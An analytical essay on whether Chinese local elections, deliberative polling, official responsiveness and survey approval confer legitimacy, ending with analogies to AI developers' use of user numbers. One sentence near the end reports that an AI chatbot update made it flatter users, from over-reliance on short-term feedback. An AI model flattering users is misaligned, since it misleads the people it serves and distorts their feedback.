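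If the number of changes did fall from 366 in one plan to 218 in the next, the drafters may have listened less, or they may have listened earlier and written a better first draft. A more useful record would show a few important suggestions, the drafters' answers, and the wording that changed as a result. An AI developer that reports only how many people it surveyed leaves out the same information.

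### How people choose their deputies

Voting is the first link, and more than a billion people can vote. They directly elect over 2.6 million deputies to county and township congresses (Xinhua, *Direct elections of county-, township-level lawmakers underway orderly in China*, 2026). From the county up, each congress elects the deputies of the next. In most of the country, county deputies elect city deputies, who elect provincial deputies, who elect the National People's Congress. Three further elections therefore separate ordinary voters from the national legislature, which elects the president.

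Beijing held direct elections for 4,898 district deputies and 11,137 township deputies on 6 November 2026. Xi voted that afternoon in Zhongnanhai, the compound where China's leaders work. Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reports that there were 13,054 polling stations across the city.

The selection of candidates had begun weeks earlier. A party, an official organisation or any ten voters in a constituency can nominate a candidate. Beijing Daily's *Initial Candidates for District and Township Congresses* (2026) reports 8,381 initial candidates for the district seats. Election committees then checked them, relying on the Party's organisation departments, which manage officials' careers, to "guard the entrance". Small groups of voters discussed the names, and the committees settled the final lists based on what they judged to be the majority's opinion. If the groups cannot agree, the law provides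 for a primary vote.

The final lists had 7,337 district candidates. The published totals do not show how many of the other nominees withdrew, lost support in the voter groups or failed the vetting. Groups of ten or more voters had nominated 85 per cent of the final candidates, and parties and official organisations had nominated 15 per cent. The share nominated by voters is high, but it does not distinguish between neighbours who sign because they admire a local doctor and employees who sign because their manager has asked them to.

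Voters did have some choice at the polls. The law requires at least a third more candidates than seats, and at most twice as many. In the constituency that includes Tencent's Beijing headquarters, three people stood for two seats, and in one Shunyi constituency two people stood for one. In Shijingshan, in the west of the city, candidates answered residents' questions about schools, sanitation and the environment two days before the vote. Voters can also reject every name on the ballot and write in somebody else, who wins a seat with enough votes.

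A challenger will find it hard to use these rights without official help, because the election committee organises all introductions of candidates to voters, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing's District and Township Elections Explained* (2026). The standing committee of the district congress appoints the election committee's members, so the sitting legislature chooses the people who run the election of its successor, under instructions that put the Party's leadership first. On election day Xi called for stronger oversight throughout the process to ensure that voters elect deputies "who meet the people's expectations", although in a contest with an open result only the voters could decide who those deputies were.

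### Standing without official backing

Yao Lifa once won a seat in the congress of Qianjiang, a city in Hubei province, as a write-in candidate. His essay *Looking Back on the Fight for Court Remedies in Direct Elections* (Yao, 2026), published on the website of a Chinese rights group, describes a candidate who had support from voters but not from officials. More than 400 voters nominated Pan Zhonglin, a politics teacher in Shihezi, in the far northwest. The election committee refused to list him because it wanted either a fairly senior official or somebody from outside the Party, and he was neither. He took the committee to court.

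Courts will usually hear only one kind of dispute about these elections, whether a person belongs on the voter list. This gives voters limited protection. In 1998 Wang Chunli and 15 others in Beijing were on the list, but their former employer neither told them about the vote nor gave them voter cards. The court held that it had no jurisdiction, and a higher court agreed. Members of the national legislature asked for proper election lawsuits in 2008, and a group of legal scholars drafted a new election law the following year, but the legislature did not add such lawsuits when it amended the law in 2010. Although Yao campaigns on this issue, the official guide to Beijing's elections also mentions the courts only in connection with the voter list.

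In 2011 dozens of people announced on social media that they would stand for election without official backing. An official of the national legislature responded that the law does not recognise "independent candidates", only those nominated by organisations or ten voters and confirmed by a committee. Liu Ping, a laid-off steelworker in Jiangxi province, gathered support for a local seat, but the authorities kept her off the ballot and police detained her around the time of the vote. In 2014 a court sentenced her to six and a half years in prison over later activism, including a call for officials to disclose their wealth.

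Eighteen Beijing residents declared themselves candidates in 2016. Police followed or confined several of them, and men outside the home of Liu Huizhen, who was trying to stand, physically stopped a BBC crew from interviewing her. In 2021, fourteen people tried to stand in Beijing, including relatives of imprisoned lawyers. They gave up within about two weeks, saying they feared for their safety. No comparable group seems to have come forward publicly in 2026. After three rounds of detention and surveillance, this is weak evidence that people are content, though it could mean that nobody wanted to stand.

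These candidates test the system in a way that ordinary candidates do not, though they are few beside a billion voters and most residents probably care more about parking than about who vets the list. The law gave them the right to seek ten signatures, the route by which 85 per cent of Beijing's final district candidates reached the ballot in 2026. But officials objected to what the candidates might do with a seat, or to their having organised at all.

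### Decisions outside the chain

Deputies sometimes use their formal powers against the government. In April 1999 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress voted on a change to the Highway Law that would have replaced road charges with a fuel tax. The bill fell one vote short of a majority, and the committee did not pass it until six months later.

Whole-process people's democracy does not extend to choosing the country's leaders. The Party's Central Committee elects the general secretary, and only Party members take part in choosing the Central Committee. For state offices, the State Council Information Office says that the congress system allows the Party to place its recommended candidates "into positions as state leaders through statutory procedures". In March 2023 the National People's Congress elected Xi president by 2,952 votes to none.

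The Party discusses its candidates for these offices with the eight minor parties beforehand and encourages those parties to criticise its work. But when they supervise the Party, they must keep to the Four Cardinal Principles, which include upholding the Party's leadership and the people's democratic dictatorship. A minor party can therefore advise against a particular person or policy, but it cannot propose that a different party make the choice.

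The courts cannot settle the matter either, because the constitution gives the National People's Congress Standing Committee the power to interpret it. No link allows the public to decide which questions are open for discussion or who belongs to "the people". A Tencent employee who voted on 6 November could help choose two of three candidates for the district congress, and could later ask the winners for a bus shelter. If she wanted a different general secretary or an end to candidate vetting, no ballot, hearing or contact point would oblige anyone to act on her request, and she could go to prison for organising other people to demand it.

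## Listening without sharing power: deliberation and responsiveness in China

Chinese officials often listen to people who have no power over them, and sometimes change their plans as a result. The Party attributes this to its duty to serve the people. Political scientists have studied how much listening changes officials' plans, and why officials listen when nobody can vote them out. In one township, officials let a random sample of residents choose the year's public works. In a later experiment, researchers asked more than 2,000 county governments for help with a welfare claim and counted the replies.

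### Persuasion without a vote

The political scientists Baogang He and Mark Warren argue in *Authoritarian Deliberation* (2011) that a ruler can be open to persuasion without giving anyone a vote, although theorists of democracy have usually assumed that deliberation needs democratic institutions. For example, a mayor who alone controls a town's budget can hear a shopkeeper's case for a new drain, find it convincing and pay for the drain. The shopkeeper then influences the decision, though the mayor keeps all the power. He and Warren call this combination authoritarian deliberation. In a later article, *Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (2017), they also rule out deceit and deference to rank as forms of persuasion.

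Chinese officials also choose the subject and venue of public discussion, whereas citizens of a democracy can raise almost any issue at any level of government. The officials mostly allow discussion of local matters, such as municipal services and the economy, and try to stop it from spreading to other topics.

Within these limits, deliberation has taken on more serious subjects. In 2005 Baogang He suggested to a workshop in Beijing that panels of citizens could examine petitions, which are complaints to government offices about matters such as land seizures. Officials dismissed the idea as too idealistic because they saw petitions as almost a matter of national security. By 2014 the city of Haining, in Zhejiang province, was running such panels. Petitioners choose jurors from a pool of 100, which includes 40 ordinary citizens and 20 local deputies. The jurors can vote on whether a government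 office has done its job, and the organisers must announce the result on the spot. An official can therefore lose an argument in public, although the city decides who is in the pool.

He and Warren accept that good deliberation needs protection from coercion, and *Authoritarian deliberation revisited* (He and Wagenaar, 2018) identifies "soft coercion" as a regular part of deliberation in China. This makes it harder to tell whether citizens were persuaded than whether officials were. If an official changes a plan after hearing a farmer, the argument probably made the difference, because the official usually has little to fear from the farmer. A farmer who accepts an official's offer for a demolished house may have found the reasoning fair, or may have thought about what the official could do next.

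Officials have practical reasons to hold these discussions. Since the market reforms that began in the late 1970s, they have had to deal with private firms, better-educated residents and many more people who can obstruct a project. Discussions let leaders hear news that subordinates might hide. Open discussion also protects officials from suspicion that a developer bought their decision, and it spreads the blame for painful choices. Beijing Review (2013), a state magazine, quotes a speaker named Chen on the open meetings in Wenling, a city in Zhejiang. Chen said that residents who had voted on a decision did not argue with officials afterwards, even if they disliked the result, because they had taken part.

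### How Zeguo chose its sewers

Zeguo is a township in Wenling with many small shoe and water pump factories. In 2005 its officials had a list of 30 possible public works that would cost about 137 million yuan in total, but they expected to raise only 40 million. They decided to let residents choose through deliberative polling, a method trademarked by the American political scientist James Fishkin. It combines a random sample with balanced discussion to find out what ordinary people want after they have thought about the question.

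Fishkin, He and colleagues (2010) helped the officials prepare the poll and describe it in *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place*. The organisers drew 275 names at random from the household registration list and offered each person 50 yuan, then about six dollars. Of the 275, 269 answered a first questionnaire, rating each project from 0 to 10. On 9 April, 257 people came to a day of discussion. They sat in sixteen groups, moderated by local schoolteachers whom the organisers had trained to hide their own opinions. Each group discussed the projects and prepared questions for panels of competing experts. At the end of the day, 235 people completed the questionnaire again in confidence.

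Opinions changed considerably in one day. The average rating of a sewage plant at Danyan rose from 7.5 to 9.1, while that of the second stage of Wenchang Park, a town square meant to improve the town's image, fell from 5.2 to 3.5. Support generally rose for projects that would serve the whole township and fell for those that would serve a few villages. Participants also learned something about the township, as their average share of correct answers to four factual questions rose from 31 to 42 per cent. There was no sign that the educated or the business owners had pulled everyone else towards their views. The comparisons of project ratings are less reliable than the turnout suggests, because each covers only 81 to 167 people.

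The township's leaders had promised in advance to fund the projects that scored highest. The local people's congress overwhelmingly approved the results, and the town built all twelve of the top-rated projects and none of the others. The Party secretary, Jiang Zhaohua, had not expected residents to rate sewage so high or roads so low. This is strong evidence that residents influenced the decision, since the leaders would have spent the money differently on their own.

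That influence began only after officials had drawn up the 30 projects, and participants could not add others to the questionnaire. The registration list also left out migrant workers, who generally keep their registration in their home villages. Zeguo had about 120,000 permanent residents and another 120,000 migrants, so perhaps half the people who would use the new sewers had no chance of selection. Two-thirds of the participants were men, because the organisers let each household decide whom to send.

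The poll was binding only because Jiang promised to follow it, and no resident could have enforced that promise. He said afterwards that he had given up some of the final decision but "we gain more power back", because residents saw the choice as legitimate and officials could carry it out more easily. He had some reason to think so, since a nearby town had given land to chemical plants without consulting anyone, and villagers there had blocked roads and rioted.

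### What became of the practice

Zeguo held a second poll on infrastructure in March 2006. Residents again cared strongly about the environment, and Jiang appointed an official for environmental affairs and found about a million yuan more for environmental projects. In 2008 the township opened its whole budget to discussion. The organisers chose 197 residents at random, and 175 took part, according to Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School. Most of the township's deputies watched the discussion, and a week later they adjusted the budget in light of it. This poll covered far more money than the first, but residents now advised the deputies, who made the decision.

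Xinhe, another township in Wenling, had by then taken a different route. From 2005 its deputies could propose and vote on budget amendments, which gave a usually passive local congress some real work. Fewsmith, in *China Leadership Monitor*, attributes this mainly to an open-minded Party secretary whom Wenling's officials persuaded. Nobody higher up had ordered either township to change. A less open-minded secretary could presumably have refused, and residents elsewhere had no way to demand the same reform.

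The practice has nevertheless outlasted the people who started it. Wenling adopted a rule in 2004 that lets residents demand a meeting with officials, and it extended budget discussions to the whole city from 2010. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, describes a public screen that shows how residents took part in the 2025 budgets of 77 departments and towns. These are real gains for the people of Wenling, who have more say over local spending than residents of many democratic cities.

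### Two paths, and the one China has taken

He and Warren predicted that deliberation could take China in either of two directions. In the first, it strengthens one-party rule. Officials use it to learn what people want and to settle disputes before they spread, which weakens the demand for a change of system.

On the second path, deliberation slowly makes the regime democratic, for four reasons:

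1. A discussion gives a decision legitimacy only if the people it affects take part, so officials have to include more of them.
2. People who have had a say come to expect one.
3. Regular discussions become institutions that officials find hard to abolish.
4. When people still disagree after a discussion, officials cannot plausibly announce a consensus and have to hold a vote.

He and Warren knew of no country that had become democratic in this way, and they expected the first path to prevail in the short term.

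Their critics doubt that the second path was ever open. According to Yan's *Where Is the Deliberative Turn Going?* (2018), the political scientist Rory Truex has compared China's participation channels to "flower vases" because the regime uses them to relieve pressure while they have little effect on policy. Zeguo's sewers are a counterexample, but Yan adds that few local governments have the will or the resources for deliberative polls. *Consolidating authoritarianism with limited democratic governance* argues that the central government let Wenling's budget reform develop because the reform restrained low-level officials and helped to stabilise authoritarian rule.

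The central government's motives do not determine the result, because rulers can get outcomes they did not intend. Many European legislatures, He and Warren point out, began as bargains in which monarchs gave their subjects a voice in return for taxes. But those subjects could refuse to pay, and they met in one assembly where they could refuse together. Chinese firms pay much of the tax that local governments depend on, but they have no such independent assembly.

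Events since 2017 support the first path. China abolished the presidential term limit, and Beijing's unofficial candidates gave up their campaigns. Meanwhile, the national legislature wrote whole-process democracy into law and opened more contact points. Discussion has become more institutional, as the second path requires, but people have no more power to choose their leaders.

Yan analysed just over 1,000 interviews from villages in Wenling and in neighbouring Yueqing, a similar city without Wenling's special institutions. Villagers who had taken part in public discussions thought better of the political system. Taking part was much more weakly linked to qualities that might lead to democratic demands, such as interest in politics and confidence in one's own political ability. The survey's researchers did not choose villages at random, and people who already trusted the government may have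 been more willing to attend the discussions.

A newer study, reported in the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025), reaches a partly different result. It surveyed 7,851 residents before a very large programme of participatory budgeting and again six months after it. Residents of the communities that took part became noticeably more active in civic life and took a more positive view of how officials governed. More active citizens could one day ask for more, as the second path predicts, but the Party hopes for citizens who are both more active and more satisfied.

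This does not prove that deliberation kept the Party in power, since economic growth, policing and censorship may have been enough. A decade is also too short to refute a long-term prediction, but the second path will remain only theoretical until some group of residents wins the right to put a forbidden subject on the agenda.

### One request, sent to 2,103 counties

Zeguo's officials chose to listen, so the poll cannot show what makes an unwilling official respond. Chen, Pan and Xu's *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* examines this question through an experiment on the online forums where county governments take questions and complaints. Officials take these forums seriously. The office that runs a forum reports to the head of the county government, who typically receives regular summaries of the complaints. Superiors also assess how fully and quickly the office handles them.

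The researchers looked for a forum in each of China's 2,869 counties and urban districts. They found 2,227 and managed to post on 2,103. Each post was written as if by a man who said he and his wife had lost their jobs and could not find work. They had a sick mother to support and a son at school, and their residential committee had told him he did not qualify for *dibao*, China's minimum-income benefit. He asked the "respected leader" to help his family get it.

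The plain request ended there. In the other three versions, the researchers added a sentence or two before the final plea:

- **Collective action.** People around him had the same difficulty, and if the government could not help, they would work out what they could do together.
- **Complaint to superiors.** If the county could not solve the problem, he would have to report it to higher officials.
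- **Loyalty.** He was a long-standing Party member who had always followed the Party's leadership.

The researchers assigned the versions at random within each prefecture, the level of government above the county. They posted them after the annual national meetings in Beijing, when officials are less busy, and checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days. They did not tell the officials about the deception, partly to avoid wasting more of the officials' time.

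| Version | Requests posted | Replies | Replies per 100 requests posted | Replies per 100 counties assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 519 | 166 | 32 | 23 |
| Collective action | 525 | 221 | 42 | 31 |
| Complaint to superiors | 531 | 215 | 40 | 30 |
| Loyalty | 528 | 190 | 36 | 26 |

Hinting at collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points, and threatening to complain raised it by 8. Chance is unlikely to explain either gain, but it could easily explain the 4-point gain from professing loyalty.

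The two right-hand columns show why published accounts give different baselines. Chen and colleagues report that 32 per cent of counties answered the plain request. In their own summary for general readers, *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*, Pan and Xu say that about a third answered, but their data table gives 23.15 per cent. Both figures come from the same 166 replies. The researchers assigned the plain request to 717 counties but could post it in only 519, and the lower figure counts the other 198 as not replying. The higher figure is the reply rate among counties with a working forum, while the lower one is a citizen's chance of an answer in a county picked at random, whether or not it has a working forum. By the lower measure, the gains from the two threats shrink to about 8 and 7 percentage points.

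Pan and Xu note that even the plain request got replies more often than similar requests to American state legislators, about 20 per cent of whom reply to constituents. Members of the US Congress reply about 40 per cent of the time on certain issues. The requests and the offices differ too much for a ranking, but Chinese citizens who write about a welfare problem clearly do sometimes get a reply.

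The threats also changed the kind of reply. Of the replies to the plain request, 66 per cent were public, compared with 76 per cent for the hint of collective action and 64 per cent for the threat of a complaint. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public reply is an easy way to reassure many discontented people at once, whereas an official who fears a superior would rather solve the problem quietly. Detailed advice on how to claim the benefit also became more common, appearing in 133 and 121 replies to the two threats, up from 91 for the plain request.

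### How much fear explains

Part of this result can be explained without assuming that officials respond to people who can hurt them. The man who hinted at collective action also told the county that his neighbours had the same trouble. A conscientious official with no fear of protest would have a reason to answer him first, since one reply could help many families. The threat to complain is better evidence that officials respond to pressure, because it adds no information about how many people need help and worked almost as well.

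The experiment provides stronger evidence that threats work than that loyalty does not. The estimated effect of loyalty is consistent with anything from a small drop in the reply rate to a gain of nearly 10 percentage points, so loyalty may help somewhat. It did raise the reply rate in counties with active forums.

Fear also cannot be the only motive, because about a third of the counties answered a man who had made no threat. Some of those officials may have wanted to help. Others may have been thinking of their performance assessments, in which case they were already under pressure from above before anyone mentioned it. The same difficulty arises in Zeguo, where no resident threatened Jiang, but he knew that neglected villagers elsewhere had rioted.

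More than half of the counties that received a threat never replied. The experiment measured only replies, because the family was fictional and could not collect a benefit. The threat to complain produced more evasive replies as well as more helpful ones. Fifty replies to the threat told the man only that his question could not be answered, often because he had left something out, compared with 33 replies to the plain request. Wu, who reran the analysis under Xu's supervision, obtained the same main estimates from the original data. This confirms the calculations but does not show whether officials would behave the same way today, or on a subject less routine than welfare.

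The experiment suggests that pressure makes officials more responsive, and that without it, responsiveness depends on their character and on what their superiors already check.

### What the state hears and what it deletes

National politics shows a similar pattern. According to Chen and colleagues, Truex compared the policy preferences of Chinese citizens with the proposals that deputies put forward in the National People's Congress and found evidence of real representation, which he called "representation within bounds". Deputies speak up for what people want on ordinary policy but keep quiet about the political system. This is compatible with his remark about flower vases, because the government can ignore a demand for better rural clinics even when a deputy passes it on accurately.

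Censorship also limits what citizens can say. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts examined which social media posts Chinese censors remove, first in a large observational study in 2013 and then in an experiment in 2014. As Chen and colleagues summarise the findings, censors concentrated on discussion of real-world collective action and left much criticism of the government alone. The leadership can learn from criticism which officials and policies are failing, whereas talk of a protest can help the protest grow. These studies date from the first years of Xi's rule, and the Party has since put more pressure on dissidents and public debate, so critics may now have less room.

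According to Chen and colleagues, the state has the same purpose when it deletes talk of collective action as when it gives better service to a man who hints at it. An official who answers him may prevent a protest, and a censor who removes a post stops one from spreading. The man also hinted at action only to the government, on a forum where officials review almost every post before publication. Had he appealed to his neighbours on social media, he would have been organising them, which is what censors look for. Citizens thus gain some influence because they might act together, while the state works to ensure that they seldom do.

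### Nobody above the top

The threat to complain depends on the hierarchy of the Chinese state, in which townships answer to counties, counties to prefectures, prefectures to provinces and provinces to the central government. A dissatisfied county resident can therefore write to three higher levels, and a superior who receives the letter can end an official's career. Chen and colleagues conclude that higher authorities use citizens to monitor lower ones, which gives citizens some ability to punish local officials.

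The ability to appeal to a higher authority shrinks with each step up the hierarchy and disappears at the top. Someone with a grievance against a provincial government can appeal only to Beijing. The Party's top leaders may listen to complaints about themselves, but no higher office can make them. Complaints about a county even add to the leaders' power by giving them information that county officials would rather hide. Similarly, a company's support team may answer faster when a customer threatens to write to the chief executive, but the chief executive has no reason to fear such a letter unless a board, court or regulator can act on it.

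Other members of the leadership can remove a general secretary. Party elders forced Hu Yaobang out of that post in 1987, partly because they thought he had been too soft on student protesters. The public had no part in the decision, and the elders were punishing Hu in part for giving ground to people outside the leadership.

Everyone else can still use collective action to put pressure on officials, including the national leadership. In late November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, people in several Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid controls. Some in Shanghai called on Xi to step down. On 7 December the government dropped most of the controls. The protests probably hastened the change, although the virus was already spreading too fast to contain and the controls were damaging the economy. The police traced and detained some of the protesters. A villager who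 threatens to report the county to the province takes a small risk for a better chance of an answer, but people who put pressure on the national leadership risk arrest.

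## Whether public approval and good results can justify uncontested power

A defender of the Chinese system can accept that the public has no way to remove its top leaders but argue that people do not want to. They can argue that life has improved, that most people say they are satisfied, and that a government that keeps delivering what people want has earned its authority. Political scientists call this performance legitimacy, a right to rule based on results instead of votes.

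China's material gains are real. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports that income per head has risen to 60 times its level when market reforms began in the late 1970s, and that more than 800 million people have left poverty since. Between 2006 and 2011, the share of the population with health insurance rose from 43 to 95 per cent.

But the defence combines three claims that need different evidence: that people approve of the government, that they would still approve if they were free to hear its critics and rivals, and that approval gives a government the right to rule unchallenged.

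### How satisfied people say they are

The longest independent series on approval is by Cunningham and colleagues at Harvard's Ash Center. In eight rounds between 2003 and 2016, a Chinese polling firm interviewed more than 31,000 people face to face and asked them to rate each level of government from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). The share satisfied with the central government rose from 86 to 93 per cent. For township governments, the lowest level in the survey, it rose from 44 to 70 per cent.

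These respondents were probably not just giving the answers expected of them. Satisfaction rose most among poorer people and in inland regions, and that pattern largely disappeared when the researchers accounted for local spending on services, road quality and the income gap between town and country. In 2003 about half of respondents also said they were dissatisfied with their township, which frightened people would be unlikely to do. But complaining about a township is fairly safe, because the Party blames local officials for many failures, so the 93 per cent satisfaction with the central government is harder to interpret.

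For the Democracy Perception Index, a newer and broader survey, the polling firm Nira Data questioned 94,146 people in 98 countries in March and April 2026. People in China were more positive about their country's direction than people in any other country surveyed, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2026). They also rated their own democracy well above how French people rated theirs.

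The survey questions partly explain China's high marks. Peaceful transfer of power was one of its best areas in Nira Data's *Democracy Perception Index 2025* (2025), which asked how likely it is that a future change of government will cause violence. Someone who expects no change of government can truthfully answer "very unlikely". Nira Data also warns that where the state restricts the media, good marks may reflect what people have had the chance to hear.

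Arnaud Bertrand, a commentator quoted in *Global democracy perception of US collapses* (Aris, 2026), rejects the idea that Chinese respondents are simply afraid. He argues that if fear produced China's net score of +14, it should also produce high scores in Russia and Belarus, which got -21 and -9. This is a good argument against dismissing all praise from authoritarian countries, but it depends on fear being equally strong in all of them.

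Surveys on fairness are less favourable. The sociologist Martin Whyte and colleagues surveyed people in person in 2004, 2009 and 2014, then questioned about 33,000 online in 2023. Between 2004 and 2023, agreement that effort is always rewarded in China fell from 62 to 28 per cent, as Mazzocco and Kennedy report in *Is It Me or the Economic System?* Respondents used to explain poverty mainly by lack of ability or effort, but in 2023 they put unequal opportunity first. The share who felt better off than five years earlier fell from 77 per cent in 2014 to 39 per cent in 2023, according to The New York Times' *Why It's So Hard for China to Fix Its Ailing Economy*.

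People may answer more frankly online than to an interviewer, so the move online could explain some of this. It probably does not explain the answers about family finances, which carry little political risk. The fairness surveys do not contradict the 2026 index, because people can believe both that their country is on the right course and that its economy treats them unfairly. The surveys do show that the public's view of the results on which performance legitimacy depends can worsen while the same people stay in power.

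### Asking without identifying anyone

Researchers can test for fear with a list experiment, which lets people disclose an opinion without revealing that it is theirs. Suppose someone wants to know how many tenants in a large building approve of the manager, and the tenants are nervous about saying so. The researcher divides them at random into two groups and gives one group three harmless statements:

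- I enjoy cooking.
- I like getting up early.
- I would rather live by the sea.

Tenants in one group report how many of three harmless statements are true for them, but not which ones, and their average is 1.4. The other group gets the same list plus a fourth statement, "I approve of the manager", and averages 2.0. Because tenants were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The extra 0.6 must come from the fourth statement, so about 60 per cent of tenants approve. A tenant who answered "two" might have meant the statements about the cooking and the sea, so nobody can tell what she thinks of the manager. If 90 per cent say they approve when the researcher asks them openly, about 30 per cent are hiding their opinion.

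A list experiment still exposes critics who answer "none" on the longer list, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would either all accept or all reject. Careless answers also distort the result. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2.0 on a list of four, and this difference of 0.5 pulls the estimate towards 50 per cent.

Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), used both methods on about 2,000 people in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November. They recruited participants online and matched the sample to the census by age, gender, income and province.

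| Statement | Agreed when asked directly, June 2020 | Agreed according to the list experiments |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65 to 70% |
| The government works for the people and responds to their needs | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is better than any other I can think of | 86% | Just over 50% |

The list experiments also found much more fear of protesting than direct questions did. Of those who said openly that they would not join a protest, only 8 per cent gave fear as the reason. In the list experiments, nearly 40 per cent of all respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. Ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say openly that they supported Xi, but the list experiments put Han support about 20 percentage points above minority support. This reversal is consistent with fear shaping open answers, since minorities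 face harsher repression.

Carter and colleagues compare their findings with a similar study in Russia, where open answers overstated support for Vladimir Putin by only 7 points. In China the average overstatement was more than 25 points. This weakens Bertrand's argument, since fear seems to inflate approval much more in China than in Russia. However, the Russian study predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

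The anthropologist Jason Hickel uses the same studies to argue that the Chinese government is popular. In *Support for government in China*, he notes that the list experiments still find support of 62 to 77 per cent, while no more than about a third of people trust the national government in the United States, France and Britain. The comparison is imperfect, because a Briton who distrusts the government may simply want the other party to win. Hickel also cites research that measured how quickly people link "government" with pleasant words and found trust nearly as high as in open surveys. Carter and colleagues doubt such tests, because people who fear online surveillance may have learned to make the safe association quickly.

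The researchers call their figures an upper bound on support because some people may not trust even a list experiment to hide their answers. But careless answers could have pulled the estimates down towards 50 per cent, although excluding inattentive respondents made little difference. The results suggest that most Chinese people supported the leadership in 2020, but far fewer than 90 per cent.

### Approval without the other side of the argument

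A list experiment measures the opinions people form under state censorship, so it cannot show what they would think without it. The experiment in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* comes closer to answering that question. Participants in China watched videos about a law. Critical videos made them more willing to send the government opposing comments, and nationalist videos made them less willing. Much of the effect seems to have come from participants' beliefs about one another, since they had thought themselves more tolerant of opposition than others were. Someone who wrongly believes that everyone else supports a law has a reason to keep quiet, and that silence then misleads others.

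Open debate would not necessarily turn people against the Party. In the list experiments by Carter and colleagues, graduates were 10 to 20 points more supportive than people who left school after early middle school, though graduates presumably find foreign news more easily. They suggest that this may reflect political teaching or a job market that favours graduates. Nobody knows how much support the Party would have under free debate.

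### Rule by the able

In *The China Model*, Daniel A. Bell offers a reason for one-party rule that does not depend on current approval. He defends local elections, but in place of national ones he favours political meritocracy, a system that aims to choose and promote leaders of superior ability and virtue. Candidates would pass examinations, prove themselves in lower posts and be judged by colleagues who know their character. Bell argues that voters are often badly informed, that rich donors sway them, and that their decisions on matters such as climate policy also affect people outside the electorate.

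One-party rule is essential to this plan because few able people would spend decades training for high office if an election could make the training worthless. The philosopher Tongdong Bai, reviewing *The China Model* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that trainees need good work to go to when their party is out of power, and that American society already provides it.

The evidence on promotions also doesn't fit Bell's theory well. His case is strongest if merit matters most near the top. But Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), cited in *Do networks or performance impact the promotion of Chinese officials?*, found that good economic performance helped county officials win promotion but made no difference for prefecture or provincial leaders. Other evidence does link growth to promotion for provincial leaders, more strongly for those with connections at the top.

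The political scientist Andrew Nathan raises a more basic objection in ChinaFile's *The Problem With the China Model*. He argues that leaders abuse power because nobody independent can check them, however well the system selected them. He also accuses Bell of comparing an ideal China with real democracies. Bell replied in ChinaFile's *A Response to Andrew Nathan* that he wants limits on leaders too. He argued that China's selection of leaders had become more meritocratic since Mao, and that the country might lose the benefits of experience and long-term planning if it held national elections. He conceded that economic growth would stop being the main source of legitimacy and that government would need more public input.

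China's results cannot settle the argument in Bell's favor, because China is one case. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *More Autocracies Worldwide* (2026), which covers 137 countries, finds that autocratic rule rarely brings better government. However, the Democracy News Alliance reports from another 2026 index that some authoritarian and hybrid states provide public goods better than struggling democracies do. Taiwan and South Korea grew quickly under dictators and kept growing after they introduced free elections, so rapid growth under one party does not show that the growth required a party that could not be removed.

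Bell recognizes that performance is a risky basis for legitimacy. If good results give a party the right to rule, bad results should take that right away, and somebody must be able to declare that the party has lost it. Bell concludes that "democracy may be necessary to legitimize meritocracy" and suggests a referendum on the whole system, perhaps every 50 years. Most citizens would vote once in their adult lives, and the vote would mean little unless opponents could campaign. Still, Bell defends the system and concedes that only the public's explicit consent can settle whether it is legitimate. Li (2025) argues in *Political Trust in China* that what Chinese citizens report in surveys is a hope that does not bind the government, because they cannot grant or withdraw trust in free elections.

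### The end of zero-COVID

China's zero-COVID policy used mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns to stop every outbreak, and for two years it was strong evidence for performance legitimacy. China reported few deaths while hundreds of thousands of Americans died. Carter and colleagues ran their surveys in 2020, so the support they found may partly reflect a real success.

In 2022 a more infectious variant made China's zero-COVID policy much harsher. Most of Shanghai's 25 million residents spent about two months under lockdown. That May the head of the World Health Organization called the policy unsustainable, and censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. People therefore could not properly weigh the main argument against a policy that officials described as the people's own. The street protests that November are a poor measure of majority opinion, because few people took part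 and many others feared the virus. By then neither the public nor the leadership had a reliable way to find out how many people still supported the policy.

The government dropped most controls within two weeks of the first protests. Defenders can fairly say that the party had to correct itself because it depends on results, and that it did so. But it decided alone when and how to reopen. Only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster dose. Officials counted some 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks, while outside estimates of the total range from about one million to nearly two million.

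Elected governments also made fatal mistakes in the pandemic, and several had more deaths per head than China. But American voters could vote out their president in 2020, while Li Qiang, the Party secretary who ran Shanghai during its lockdown, became China's premier in March 2023. Even if 70 per cent of people sincerely supported the leadership in 2020, that support could not authorise its decisions in 2022, because people had no way to withdraw it.

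### What user numbers show

In October 2025, OpenAI said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. An executive might reasonably take this as a sign that the company is serving the public well, and might then treat it as permission to keep making decisions alone.

The figure shows that many people find the product useful at its price, which is zero for most of them. It is weaker evidence that they approve of the company's decisions. Some use a chatbot because their employer bought it, and others may like its answers but object to how the company trained it. Ratings can mislead even about quality. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, saying it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

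A survey of users also leaves out everyone who tried the product and gave it up, or never wanted it. In this respect the Ash Center's surveys are better evidence, because they sampled the whole population. A poll of users is closer to a poll of Party members, whom Carter and colleagues found to be about 10 points more supportive than non-members.

Developers have a much stronger case than the Party that their users' approval would survive open debate, because in most countries those users can read harsh criticism of them and switch to a rival. But switching developers doesn't let users decide how fast any of them should build. A copywriter who would like the whole industry to slow down may pay for a chatbot only because her competitors have one, and her subscription then counts as support for the pace she dislikes.

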